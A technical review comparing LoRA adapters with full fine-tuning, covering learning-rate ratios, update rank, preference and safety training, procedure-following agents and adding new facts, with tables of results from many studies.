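With adapters of about 200 parameters, the two general models got 80% and 87% of the gain from full training, but the mathematics model got only 29%. Even with 100,352 parameters, the mathematics model scored 4.5 points below full training. It also had the most to gain, which suggests that a tiny update is enough mainly when training has little left to change. Morris and colleagues chose the best of seven learning rates for each adapter size but took the full-training scores from another study, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

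Within the Qwen2.5 family, they found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best score, in absolute numbers and not just as a share of the model. They speculate that a handful of parameters might be enough to adapt a trillion-weight model to many tasks. If so, the adapter size needed would depend more on the base model than on the difficulty of the task.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after their developers applied full-parameter reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over almost all the weight matrices. Supervised fine-tuning,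 by contrast, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

They then tested whether the unchanged weights mattered. After training a model in full, they repeated the training from the same starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The second model did slightly better than the first, averaging 41.9 instead of 40.3 on a set of reasoning tests after preference training, and 72.2 instead of 69.8 on MATH500 after reinforcement learning. This method does not yet save compute, because it takes a full run to find out which weights to select. But runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

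However, reinforcement learning usually takes very small steps, so training may have moved many of the "unchanged" weights by amounts too small to be counted. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight of that size has to move by about 0.00003 before its saved value changes. Mukherjee and colleagues also ignored differences of up to 0.00001.

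The type of data made more difference than the type of training. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written itself, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on text unlike the model's own changed more than 90% of them. This fits the idea that weights change more when a model has more to learn, since a model already gives its own answers a high probability and has little to learn from their wording.

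They also found that although reinforcement learning changed few weights, the change to each matrix had on average more than 99% of the highest possible rank. This seems to contradict the hypothesis behind LoRA, but it doesn't show that the task needed a high-rank update. LoRA changes almost every entry of a matrix, but in only a few directions. In Thinking Machines' experiments, rank-1 adapters still did as well as full training. The two results are probably compatible because rank counts every independent direction, however small the change in it, and a scattering of small changes almost always has high rank.

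### Learning rates that favour one method

Many comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning are hard to trust because the two methods have very different best learning rates, and an experiment that uses one rate for both is probably training at least one of them badly. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8, and early evidence suggested a ratio of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps.

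O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33. LoRA's best learning rate was close to 0.001 for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, while full training did best near 0.00003. The two results are closer than they look, because O'Neill and colleagues tested rates about a factor of three apart, so the nearest other ratios they could have found were about 10 and 100. They also warn that their data do not determine the ratio precisely, because the loss hardly changes near the best rate.

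Thinking Machines also kept the learning rate constant, whereas O'Neill and colleagues lowered it gradually towards the end of each run. When they tried a constant rate of 0.001 with LoRA on Qwen3-8B, the loss was 0.045 nats higher on average. That is more than five times the average gap between LoRA and full training on their smallest model, so the schedule mattered more in this case than the choice between the two methods. A constant schedule would therefore favour a lower rate for LoRA and a smaller ratio.

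Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, offer a theory to explain the ratio. They look for the learning rate $\eta$ at which the change in a layer's output from one training step neither vanishes nor explodes as the model gets wider. In full fine-tuning, a step moves each weight by about $\eta$. Each output adds up the effects of $n$ weights, where $n$ is the layer's width, so it changes by about $\eta n$. The best learning rate should therefore be proportional to $1/n$.

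In the usual LoRA set-up, with random numbers in $A$, zeros in $B$ and a scale that falls as $1/r$, the output changes by an amount of order

$$\max(\eta,\ \eta^2 n)$$

This change stays constant if $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is much higher than $1/n$ for a wide model. But if $B$ starts with random numbers, $A$ starts at zero and the scale is fixed at 1, the change is of order $\eta n$, as in full training, so the two methods should work best at similar learning rates.

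Their experiments mostly confirmed this. With the second set-up, the best learning rates for LoRA and full training were close for several language and image models and for reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-weight Llama, but not for RoBERTa-large, an older text-classification model. So the ratio of 10 or 33 applies to only one LoRA set-up. A developer who uses the second set-up can search for a good rate with LoRA on cheaper hardware, then try it in full training. The theory is only a rough guide, since it treats one layer and one training example at a time. It also predicts that in the usual set-up the ratio should double when a model becomes four times as wide, but Thinking Machines found no such trend.

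The same problem affects comparisons between versions of LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants designed to improve on it. One of them, PiSSA, starts the adapter from the main directions of the original weight matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. The table shows math accuracy after training Gemma-3-1B at four of the twelve learning rates they tried.

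| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.002 | 13.3% | 9.6% |

PiSSA seems much better than LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002 and worse at 0.002, but their best scores are almost identical. The other variants behaved similarly. Once Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rates, the best scores for all the methods were generally within one or two percentage points of each other. They traced much of the difference in the best learning rates to the curvature of the loss at the start of training. The curvature was about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA, so PiSSA needed smaller steps to avoid overshooting.

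They also looked at 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 had used a fixed learning rate. They did not test full fine-tuning, but their results are a good reason to distrust any comparison of training methods that uses a single learning rate.

Ghosh and colleagues made one such comparison, using a learning rate of 0.00005 for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. For the models that O'Neill and colleagues tested, this is close to the best rate for full fine-tuning but only a twentieth of the best rate for LoRA. Llama 2 may behave differently, but Ghosh and colleagues' LoRA models may have stayed close to the base model partly because the learning rate was too low. If so, their results are weaker evidence about what an adapter can learn than they seem.

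A poorly chosen learning rate can also make full fine-tuning look worse than it is. O'Neill and colleagues first fully fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at a learning rate of 0.0001, which turned out to be too high. When they lowered it to 0.00004, the loss came within 0.003 nats of LoRA's.

### Preference training and safety training

Most of these results come from supervised training and from reinforcement learning in mathematics, and there is less direct evidence on preference training. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to train a LoRA model against a reward based on preferences. The LoRA model's answers beat those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 47.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a published model that another team had trained in full with PPO.

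This suggests that LoRA is at least competitive, but the LoRA run lasted 100 steps, while the fully trained model had the equivalent of 40. The full model's team had found its best results in a range that included this length, so they hadn't stopped too early. Still, a comparison with another team's finished model can't separate the effect of LoRA from the teams' other choices.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *LoRTA* (2024) applied it to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. An adapter with about 4,000 parameters reached about the same validation loss as a rank-1 LoRA adapter with 524,000. Higher ranks did not help, although they had helped in instruction tuning. DPO may therefore need very little capacity, but this comparison is between two narrow methods, and both might fall short of full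 fine-tuning.

Other studies of preference training have the same limitation. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports over 300 experiments that vary the dataset, alignment method and model, but it focuses on LoRA and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used LoRA for every DPO run, and *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) used rank-16 LoRA for all the preference methods it compared. These studies show that researchers are willing to use LoRA for preference training, but showing that it loses nothing would require comparing it with full fine-tuning on the same preference data, using the best learning rate for each.

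The information argument gives some reason to expect LoRA to do well in such a test. A label marking the better of two answers carries at most one bit. But in DPO, the answers often come from other models, and the model being trained may also learn their wording. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed only about a fifth of the weights when the model had already trained on similar text, and more than 90% when it had not. LoRA is therefore safer for DPO after supervised fine-tuning on similar answers than for DPO on unfamiliar text.

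Teaching a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that supervised training on refusals with LoRA made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their reasoning stayed close to its earlier level. This held for several model sizes and architectures, on two safety benchmarks and four reasoning benchmarks.

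Rank-1 adapters were enough to achieve the best balance between safety and reasoning. Training the middle layers worked better than training early or late ones, and adapting one of the feed-forward matrices in each layer could work better than adapting all of them. The proposed explanation is that refusing takes a low-rank change, whereas reasoning depends on a high-rank structure that a small adapter mostly doesn't change. This fits the finding by Chen, Perin and colleagues that a new output layer was nearly enough to make base models refuse openly harmful questions. But refusing is only one part of safe behaviour, and probably one of the simplest to specify.

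*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full training under tighter controls on a narrower task, classifying prompts by safety. The researchers trained an encoder, a model that reads text but does not write it, 15 times with each method. With the original learning rates, full training was about two percentage points ahead, and the equivalence test was inconclusive. After the researchers chose new learning rates using separate data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full training 84.07%, close enough to count as equivalent even with a margin of one point. Most of the change came from LoRA, which gained 1.88 points with its new rate, while full training lost 0.56.

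## Behaviour that low-rank adapters have learned badly

In most of the tests where LoRA matched full fine-tuning, the model had to give a single answer, such as a reply to an instruction, a solution to a maths problem or a refusal. Companies also want agents that follow a fixed procedure through a long conversation. In July 2026, Dennis and colleagues reported that LoRA was far worse than full fine-tuning at teaching models to do this, and concluded that procedures need a high-rank update. Their scores are evidence against the rule that behaviour always fits in a small update, but the evidence for their explanation is much weaker.

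### Following a flowchart

Dennis and colleagues wrote three customer-service procedures as flowcharts. Each step is a turn by the agent or the customer, and at some steps the route depends on what the customer has said. Booking a trip takes 14 steps, with 86 possible routes, ignoring loops. Technical support for the video-call service Zoom also has 14 steps, and an insurance claim has 55 steps and 2,381 routes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,912 training conversations for travel, 6,264 for Zoom and 2,700 for insurance, each following a sampled route. The conversations never mention the flowchart, so a model trained on them must learn from examples when to ask for more details, when to present options and when to stop.

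The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the travel procedure and an 8-billion-parameter one on the other two. They put LoRA adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix, so the poor results don't come from adapting attention alone. Each trained model then held 200 conversations with Claude, which played the customer and scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The table gives the scores for task success, which means carrying out the procedure correctly to a proper end. Each cell shows Claude's score first, then the score from GPT-4.1, which graded the same conversations as a check.

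| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.54 / 3.64 | 2.10 / 3.10 | 4.11 / 4.32 |
| Zoom support | 3.99 / 4.34 | 4.14 / 4.43 | 4.50 / 4.56 |
| Insurance | 1.90 / 3.15 | 2.10 / 3.33 | 4.47 / 4.17 |

In travel, the team also tried ranks 16 and 64. All four ranks scored between 2.10 and 2.54 with Claude as the judge, and the highest rank did worst. The LoRA models reached some kind of ending in at least 95% of conversations, but they often skipped a decision or left out required information before that.

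The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Averaged over the five criteria, rank 32 was 2.17 points behind full training in insurance with Claude as the judge, but 0.85 behind with GPT-4.1. For Zoom, the gap was 0.90 with Claude and 0.22 with GPT-4.1. Both judges still preferred full training in every comparison. Claude also wrote the training conversations, but both methods used them, so a bias towards its own style wouldn't obviously favour either one.

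LoRA still predicted the text of unseen conversations better than full training did. In travel, its average loss at rank 32 fell to 0.81, compared with 0.89 for full training. Dennis and colleagues take this to mean that the adapter learned the wording without learning the decisions. They point out that LoRA's loss on the last four turns rose from 0.92 to 0.97 after the third pass through the data, while full training's kept falling. But full training's loss on those turns only fell to 1.00, so LoRA predicted them better throughout.

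A model can have a lower loss and still behave worse, because most tokens in a conversation are wording and only a few determine which step comes next. The loss is also measured on conversations that Claude has conducted correctly so far, whereas in the behavioural test the model has to continue from its own earlier turns, including any mistakes. Even so, the result is hard to explain by limited capacity, because an adapter too small to store what the conversations teach should have predicted them worse.

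### The rank of the full update

To explain the failure, Dennis and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fully trained ones and applied singular value decomposition to the difference. This writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece multiplies the component of the layer's input along one direction, $v_i$, by $\sigma_i$ and adds the result to the output along one direction, $u_i$. The squared size of the whole update is the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the sum of the $r$ largest pieces is the closest rank-$r$ matrix to the update, so no rank-128 adapter can match the update more closely than the sum of the 128 largest pieces does.

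Those 128 pieces captured 43% of the update's squared size in travel, 51% in Zoom support and 43% in insurance. The effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the update is spread over, averaged 888 in travel, 761 in Zoom support and 1,026 in insurance. The feed-forward matrices were the hardest to approximate, and in the travel model rank 128 captured only 27% to 30% of their squared size. Dennis and colleagues conclude that no other learning rate, optimizer or starting point could have made LoRA work, since even a perfect rank-128 adapter would leave out about half of the update.

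This doesn't follow, because an adapter has to produce the behaviour and doesn't have to copy the update. Suppose a layer has three input directions, the task uses only the first, and full training happens to arrive at

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose full fine-tuning produces a weight update with singular values 3, 3 and 1. The task needs only the smallest component, because the other two act on inputs that never occur in it. The best rank-2 approximation keeps the two larger components, which make up 18/19 (95%) of the squared size, and loses the behaviour completely. A rank-1 update containing only the smallest component does the whole task with 5% of the squared size. So decomposing one solution can't show that every solution needs a high rank, and the size of a component doesn't show how much it matters to the task.

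Something similar happens in real models. Mukherjee and colleagues found that full reinforcement learning makes updates of nearly full rank, even though rank-1 adapters can do as well in that kind of training. In *PHLoRA*, Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025) tested the point more directly for supervised fine-tuning. They fully fine-tuned Amazon's Nova models, reduced each update to its 32 largest components and tested the models again. For the smallest model, the reduced update on financial questions kept 44% of the full update's squared size and scored 83.5%, compared with 85.0% for the full update. On medical exam questions, it kept 37% and scored 60.8%, compared with 60.5%.

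Both shares are within or below the range of 43% to 51% that Dennis and colleagues found at rank 128, yet the models lost almost no accuracy. But the cut lowered the largest Nova model's exact-match score on the financial questions from 62.5% to 55.2%. These tasks also need only short answers, and the untrained models scored near zero on them largely because they hadn't been told the required format. Learning a procedure may well need a more complicated update.

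Some evidence also supports Dennis and colleagues. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the largest component of each update and scaled it up to the size of the full update. After reinforcement learning, this recovered about 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. Updates from supervised fine-tuning, or from training on another model's answers, needed many more components. Dennis and colleagues used this latter kind of training, so it isn't surprising that their updates were hard to compress. But this finding again concerns compressing a finished update, whereas LoRA trains a low-rank update from the start.

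In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-1 adapter by reinforcement learning and found that it had almost nothing in common with the largest component of a full update. If their adapter reasoned as well as the rank-1 adapters in Thinking Machines' experiments, there are at least two very different rank-1 solutions.

Ye and colleagues also found that keeping only the largest piece usually weakened the model's other abilities. One Qwen model's score on a safety benchmark fell from 77.4% to 73.2%, and they conclude that the many small pieces preserve such abilities. However, the instruction-tuned model it apparently started from scored 78.3% with no update. The damage may therefore have come from scaling up the remaining piece, and the small pieces may not have stored anything about safety.

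### Other explanations for the failure

The training settings could also explain much of the gap. Dennis and colleagues used a single LoRA learning rate, 0.0002, for every rank and procedure. This is ten times their rate for full training, which matches the ratio Thinking Machines found, but the best ratio could differ between experiments, so a search was still needed. Dennis and colleagues argue that a different rate wouldn't have helped because LoRA's loss had already reached its minimum. However, their own results weaken this argument by showing that loss is a poor guide to behaviour in this task.

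They also set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, which cancels LoRA's usual division by $r$. With Adam, the first training step moves every entry of $B$ by about the learning rate, and for a single example all these changes push the output the same way. So the first step at rank 128 shifts the output about eight times as far as at rank 16. This might be why higher ranks did worse in travel, since they may have needed a lower learning rate.

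The choice of when to stop training may be a more serious problem. For full fine-tuning, the team used the version with the lowest loss on held-out conversations, which in the travel domain came after four passes through the data. For LoRA, they list 20 passes and mention no such selection, although the rank-32 adapter's loss was already rising after the third. If they tested the adapters after all 20 passes, they compared a fully fine-tuned model at its lowest held-out loss with badly overtrained LoRA models.

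The LoRA models' scores for using the customer's information correctly do suggest that fine-tuning damaged the model. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran the same 3-billion-weight model on the travel task without fine-tuning, while a program gave it instructions at each step. It scored 3.93 for task success and 4.69 for using the customer's information correctly, where the LoRA models scored between 2.08 and 2.27. The program made the task easier, but the model could evidently keep track of a customer's dates and budget before fine-tuning. A lack of capacity to learn a new procedure wouldn't explain why the LoRA models were so bad at this.

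Dennis and some of his co-authors work at i14, which Creative Destruction Lab's profile *i14* describes as making it feasible for firms to create their own domain-specific models. This gives them a commercial interest in the subject, though not clearly in LoRA's failure. That interest is another reason to want a replication by a different group, ideally on models other than Qwen and on procedures outside customer service.

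### Judging whether a prompt is safe

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, from October 2026, shows how training settings can make LoRA perform consistently worse than full training. The researchers trained models with 400 million weights to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe prompts. With learning rates fixed in advance, their encoder scored 84.63% after full training and 82.57% with LoRA. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the lowest-scoring full-training run.

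As described earlier, the gap vanished when the researchers tuned both learning rates. LoRA was also much more sensitive to the rate than full training. On validation data, LoRA scored up to 86.9% at lower rates, 83.6% at the original rate and only 68.0% at five times that rate. Full training never fell below 83.2% over the same range of multiples. A bad learning rate can therefore lower LoRA's score by almost 19 points on a task it can learn as well as full training.

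The researchers also varied what the model had to produce, using a decoder (a model that writes text) of the same size. They kept the original learning rates for this part.

| What the decoder produces | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| A label from an added classification layer | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| The label as a written word | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| The written label, then a one-sentence reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

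The researchers had predicted that LoRA would fall further behind as the output became more demanding, but writing the label as a word made little difference, and adding a reason closed the gap. The model writes the reason after the label, so the reason can't influence the decision when the model is in use. It must have helped by changing what the model learned in training.

A longer answer alone wasn't enough. When the researchers replaced the reasons with one fixed sentence of about the same length, LoRA scored 78.2%. With reasons taken from other prompts that had the same label, it scored 81.1%, keeping 60% of the gain. Some of the gain may only reflect poor tuning, because halving the learning rate raised LoRA's score with the label alone by 1.67 points. But if the adapter's capacity had been the limit, giving it more to learn should have lowered its score.

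Both LoRA and full training also did badly at teaching models to recognise harmless prompts that look harmful. The trained models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of these prompts, while an 8-billion-parameter model given only written instructions flagged 2% to 3%. That gap is much wider than any between LoRA and full training in this study, although the larger model had other advantages too.

### What a decisive test would hold fixed

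Sorting prompts is far simpler than handling an insurance claim, so these results don't show that tuning would fix LoRA's poor performance on procedures. A decisive test would use the same base model and conversations for both methods, with an equally thorough search for each method's learning rate, including at every LoRA rank. For both methods, training would stop based on how well the model handles a separate set of practice conversations, since loss is unreliable here. Each run would be repeated with several random seeds, and the largest difference that counts as a tie would be set beforehand.

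The test should include the untrained model, with and without the flowchart in its prompt, to show whether training added a skill or damaged one. The flowchart defines every permitted route, so much of the scoring could be done by checking which steps the agent took and in what order, and less would depend on a judge's taste. The comparison should also cover giving the feed-forward matrices a higher rank than the rest, which Dennis and colleagues suggest but didn't try.

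One could test the argument from rank without any new training by cutting the fully trained travel model's update down to its 128 largest components and running the 200 conversations again. If the model still followed the procedure, rank 128 would be enough to express the behaviour, and LoRA's failure would have to come from how it was trained. If the model failed, that would show only that this particular update can't be compressed that far, and a well-tuned adapter might still succeed.

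## Adding new facts by fine-tuning

Simple arithmetic suggests that a small adapter probably has enough room for most collections of facts a developer would want to add. This weakens the usual argument for the other half of the common rule, that new facts need full-parameter training because adapters can't store them. Adapters and fully trained models both often recall new facts badly, and the form of the training text seems to matter more than the number of trained weights.

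### How much an adapter could hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained every weight of language models from scratch on made-up biographies. They generated the biographies at random, so they knew how many bits of information the facts contained and could calculate how many each model had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

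A rank-16 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 42 million weights. (Thinking Machines' rounded figure of 3 million for a rank-1 adapter implies 48 million.) At 2 bits per weight, the adapter could hold at most about 84 million bits. If each token of text takes 1 bit to store, that is enough for a corpus of about 84 million tokens, or several hundred novels.

This is only a rough ceiling, since few fine-tuning runs show a fact even 100 times. An adapter also has to work with the frozen model's internal representations, which may barely distinguish two unfamiliar names. Even the figure of 2 bits per weight depends on the content. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits per weight in models trained from scratch on random strings. A model may also have stored a fact but be unable to produce it when asked.

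### Storing a phone book

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the storage of knowledge in adapters. The study used only LoRA, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with ranks from 2 to 1,024. In its PhoneBook test, the model learns invented names and phone numbers and must reproduce each number exactly. In CounterFact, an existing test, the model learns false statements such as "Paris is in Italy" that contradict what it already knows. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

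Recall held up to a certain load and then dropped sharply. Higher-rank adapters could store more before this happened, but adapters of about rank 4 stored the most per trained weight. In a larger test with 64,000 tokens of phone book entries, a single rank-32 adapter did not stay accurate. Eight rank-4 adapters, with the same total number of weights and an eighth of the entries each, did stay accurate as long as the researchers always switched on the right one.

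Back and colleagues conclude that each rank has a finite capacity, but the amounts of data are far too small to have filled the adapters. A phone book entry takes roughly 25 tokens, so 64,000 tokens hold about 2,500 phone numbers. Each number has ten random digits, which carry 33 bits, so the total is about 83,000 bits. At 2 bits per weight, a rank-32 adapter on the Llama model should have room for roughly 2,000 times that.

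The length of training may explain the results better than capacity does. Every PhoneBook run lasted 1,500 steps of eight examples, or 12,000 examples, however long the phone book was. If each example was one entry, an adapter was trained on each of 40 numbers 300 times, but on each of 2,500 numbers only about five times. And if each of the eight small adapters had its own 1,500 steps, their training repeated each number eight times as often as the single large adapter's did. Higher ranks may have done better partly because they learn more in a fixed number of steps. Running each test until recall stopped improving would show how much of the limit is due to capacity.

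The team also found that adapters on only the feed-forward matrices always worked better than adapters on only the attention matrices, as in Thinking Machines' experiments. Adapters in the first half of the layers generally stored facts better than those in the second half.

### Why repeating the source is not enough

Limited capacity can't explain the low scores on PaperQA, another test by Back and colleagues. The test has 450 questions about the introductions of 15 recent research papers, and GPT-4.1 scores the answers from 0 to 10. An introduction averages 947 tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of what a rank-16 adapter could hold in theory. After 1,000 steps of training on the original text, the Llama model scored only 3.2 and the Qwen model 4.6.

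Training on 40 question-and-answer pairs per introduction raised the scores to 5.9 and 5.4. Llama's best score, 6.8, came from training on a mixture of the pairs, summaries, rewritten versions and the original text. Part of the gain may come from practice at answering questions, since the test also consists of questions, and the same may be true of Zhao and colleagues' Gemini runs. But summaries and rewritten versions, which gave no such practice, also worked better than the original text.

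In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues had already found one reason why models learn so little from a single wording of a fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then complete the statement in that order but could not answer who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Next-token training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but doesn't directly make A more probable after B.

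Models also often fail to recall facts in reverse after pretraining, where every weight can change, so the size of the update isn't the cause. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

The reversal curse has exceptions. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, confirmed that models generally handle reversals better when the facts are in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. But fine-tuning sometimes generalised to reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Generalisation also improved when the researchers had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added those inferences to the training data. They did not compare LoRA with full training.

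Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) took the idea of varying the text much further in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*. They started with 265 articles and books from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. A GPT-4 model listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote new passages about how they relate to one another. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of questions about the texts correctly without access to them, and full-parameter training on the new passages raised this to 56.2%. Training on the original texts did not help.

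The new passages add few facts to the source, but they state each one in many orders and beside many other facts, so the model has more ways to retrieve it. This took about 350 generated tokens for every original token. Accuracy rose only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of generated text, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much text.

### The prompt, the cache or the weights

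*Where Should a Document Live* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) compares three places to put new information: the prompt, the model's internal representations and its weights. It is also one of the few studies to train both LoRA adapters and full models on the same new facts. It covers fictional patient records (LongHealth), stories and articles (QuALITY), research papers (QASPER), company earnings reports (FinQA) and IBM support notes (TechQA).

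The middle option uses the model's key-value (KV) cache. For each input token, every layer stores a key vector and a value vector in this cache. Attention uses these vectors when the model processes later tokens. The Cartridges method trains a short artificial cache for each document, much as prefix-tuning trains vectors to place before the input. Another method, Compaction, computes a smaller cache from the full one without training.

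One study trained a separate adapter, cache or full copy of Qwen3-8B for each document. A larger model wrote questions about the document, and Qwen3-8B answered them with the text in its prompt. The model was then trained to make the same predictions without the text. With LoRA, this method scored 64.6 on average, compared with 60.9 for ordinary next-token training on the same answers.

The table gives scores out of 100 when the model has the right document for each question. The adapters are rank 64, and the caches are half their original size.

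| Where the document is | LongHealth | QuALITY | QASPER | FinQA | TechQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Prompt | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Cache, by Compaction | 87.7 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Cache, by Cartridges | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| Weights, by LoRA | 75.3 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
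| Weights, by full training | 69.0 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |

LoRA did better than full training on average, contrary to the common rule. Full training fell furthest behind on QASPER and FinQA, where an answer in the wrong form loses points, while the difference on TechQA could be due to chance. The fully trained models may therefore have learned the documents about as well but become worse at answering in the required format. The team lists one learning rate for each method and no search for the best, so full training might have matched LoRA at a lower rate.

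The results for the cache methods depend on the model. On Gemma-3-12B, Compaction averaged 65.2, close to the 68.9 for the prompt, but Cartridges reached only 37.3, well below LoRA's 50.8. However, Compaction needs a fairly large cache. On FinQA, Qwen's score fell from 66.4 to 19.3 when Compaction reduced the cache to a twentieth of its original size.

### Other direct comparisons of LoRA and full training

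The capacity argument also concerns much larger amounts of new information than one document of 1,000 to 12,000 tokens. *KORE* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared full training with LoRA after putting more facts into one model. It used recent news and new entities to train LLaVA-v1.5, a 7-billion-weight model that reads text and images. Full training changed 6.8 billion weights and LoRA 340 million. On a combined measure of new knowledge, the model scored 7.1 before this training, 16.6 after full training and 16.8 after LoRA. Full training scored higher on exact matches, and LoRA scored higher on word overlap with the right answers.

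Jiang and colleagues also expanded each news item into a conversation of up to ten rounds, with added image descriptions and short questions, and restricted the adapter to directions that the model's earlier knowledge used little. The score more than doubled, to 36.0, with the same number of trained weights as ordinary LoRA. They made both changes at once, but the restriction was meant to protect old knowledge, so the new data probably produced most of the gain. Training twenty times as many weights made no overall difference.

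Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, report results that look better for full training. They trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on questions generated from Wikidata, a database of facts. As the models got larger, the loss fell at almost the same rate with rank-16 LoRA as with full training. But in the fitted curves, full training's loss was about 16% lower than LoRA's at every size.

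However, the training data contained none of the test facts, so that gap doesn't measure how well the models remembered the facts they were trained on. A model could answer a test question correctly only by using knowledge from pretraining or by guessing. Full fine-tuning may have been better at drawing out that knowledge or at learning the style of the answers.

Two of these three comparisons test recall of new facts, and neither finds an overall advantage for full training, but they don't rule one out for much larger bodies of knowledge. The KuaiRP team chose full training for a role-playing model that had to learn a whole fictional world, and continued pretraining on billions of tokens could exceed the capacity of even a large adapter.

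### Retrieval against training

Instead of training facts into the model, developers can use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2024) compared this with further full-parameter training on the same text. One test used multiple-choice questions about events after the models' training data ended. Mistral 7B answered 48% correctly at first, 50% after training on the articles, and 59% after training on the articles with ten paraphrases of each. With retrieval and no further training, it answered almost 88% correctly.

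That comparison was unfair to fine-tuning by current standards, because the training used only ten paraphrases and no questions. Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Yang and colleagues' fully trained model scored 56.2% and the base model with retrieval scored 60.4%, so training achieved about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. In the study by Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues, LoRA with well-designed training data still scored nine points lower than putting the document in the prompt.

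Training and retrieval also work well together. When Yang and colleagues gave their trained model retrieved passages, it reached 62.6%, a little above retrieval alone. Back and colleagues found larger gains in some cases. On QuALITY, Qwen3-8B scored 72.9% with the whole text in its prompt and 76.3% when they also merged three relevant adapters into the model. With the adapters but not the text, it scored 46.3%.

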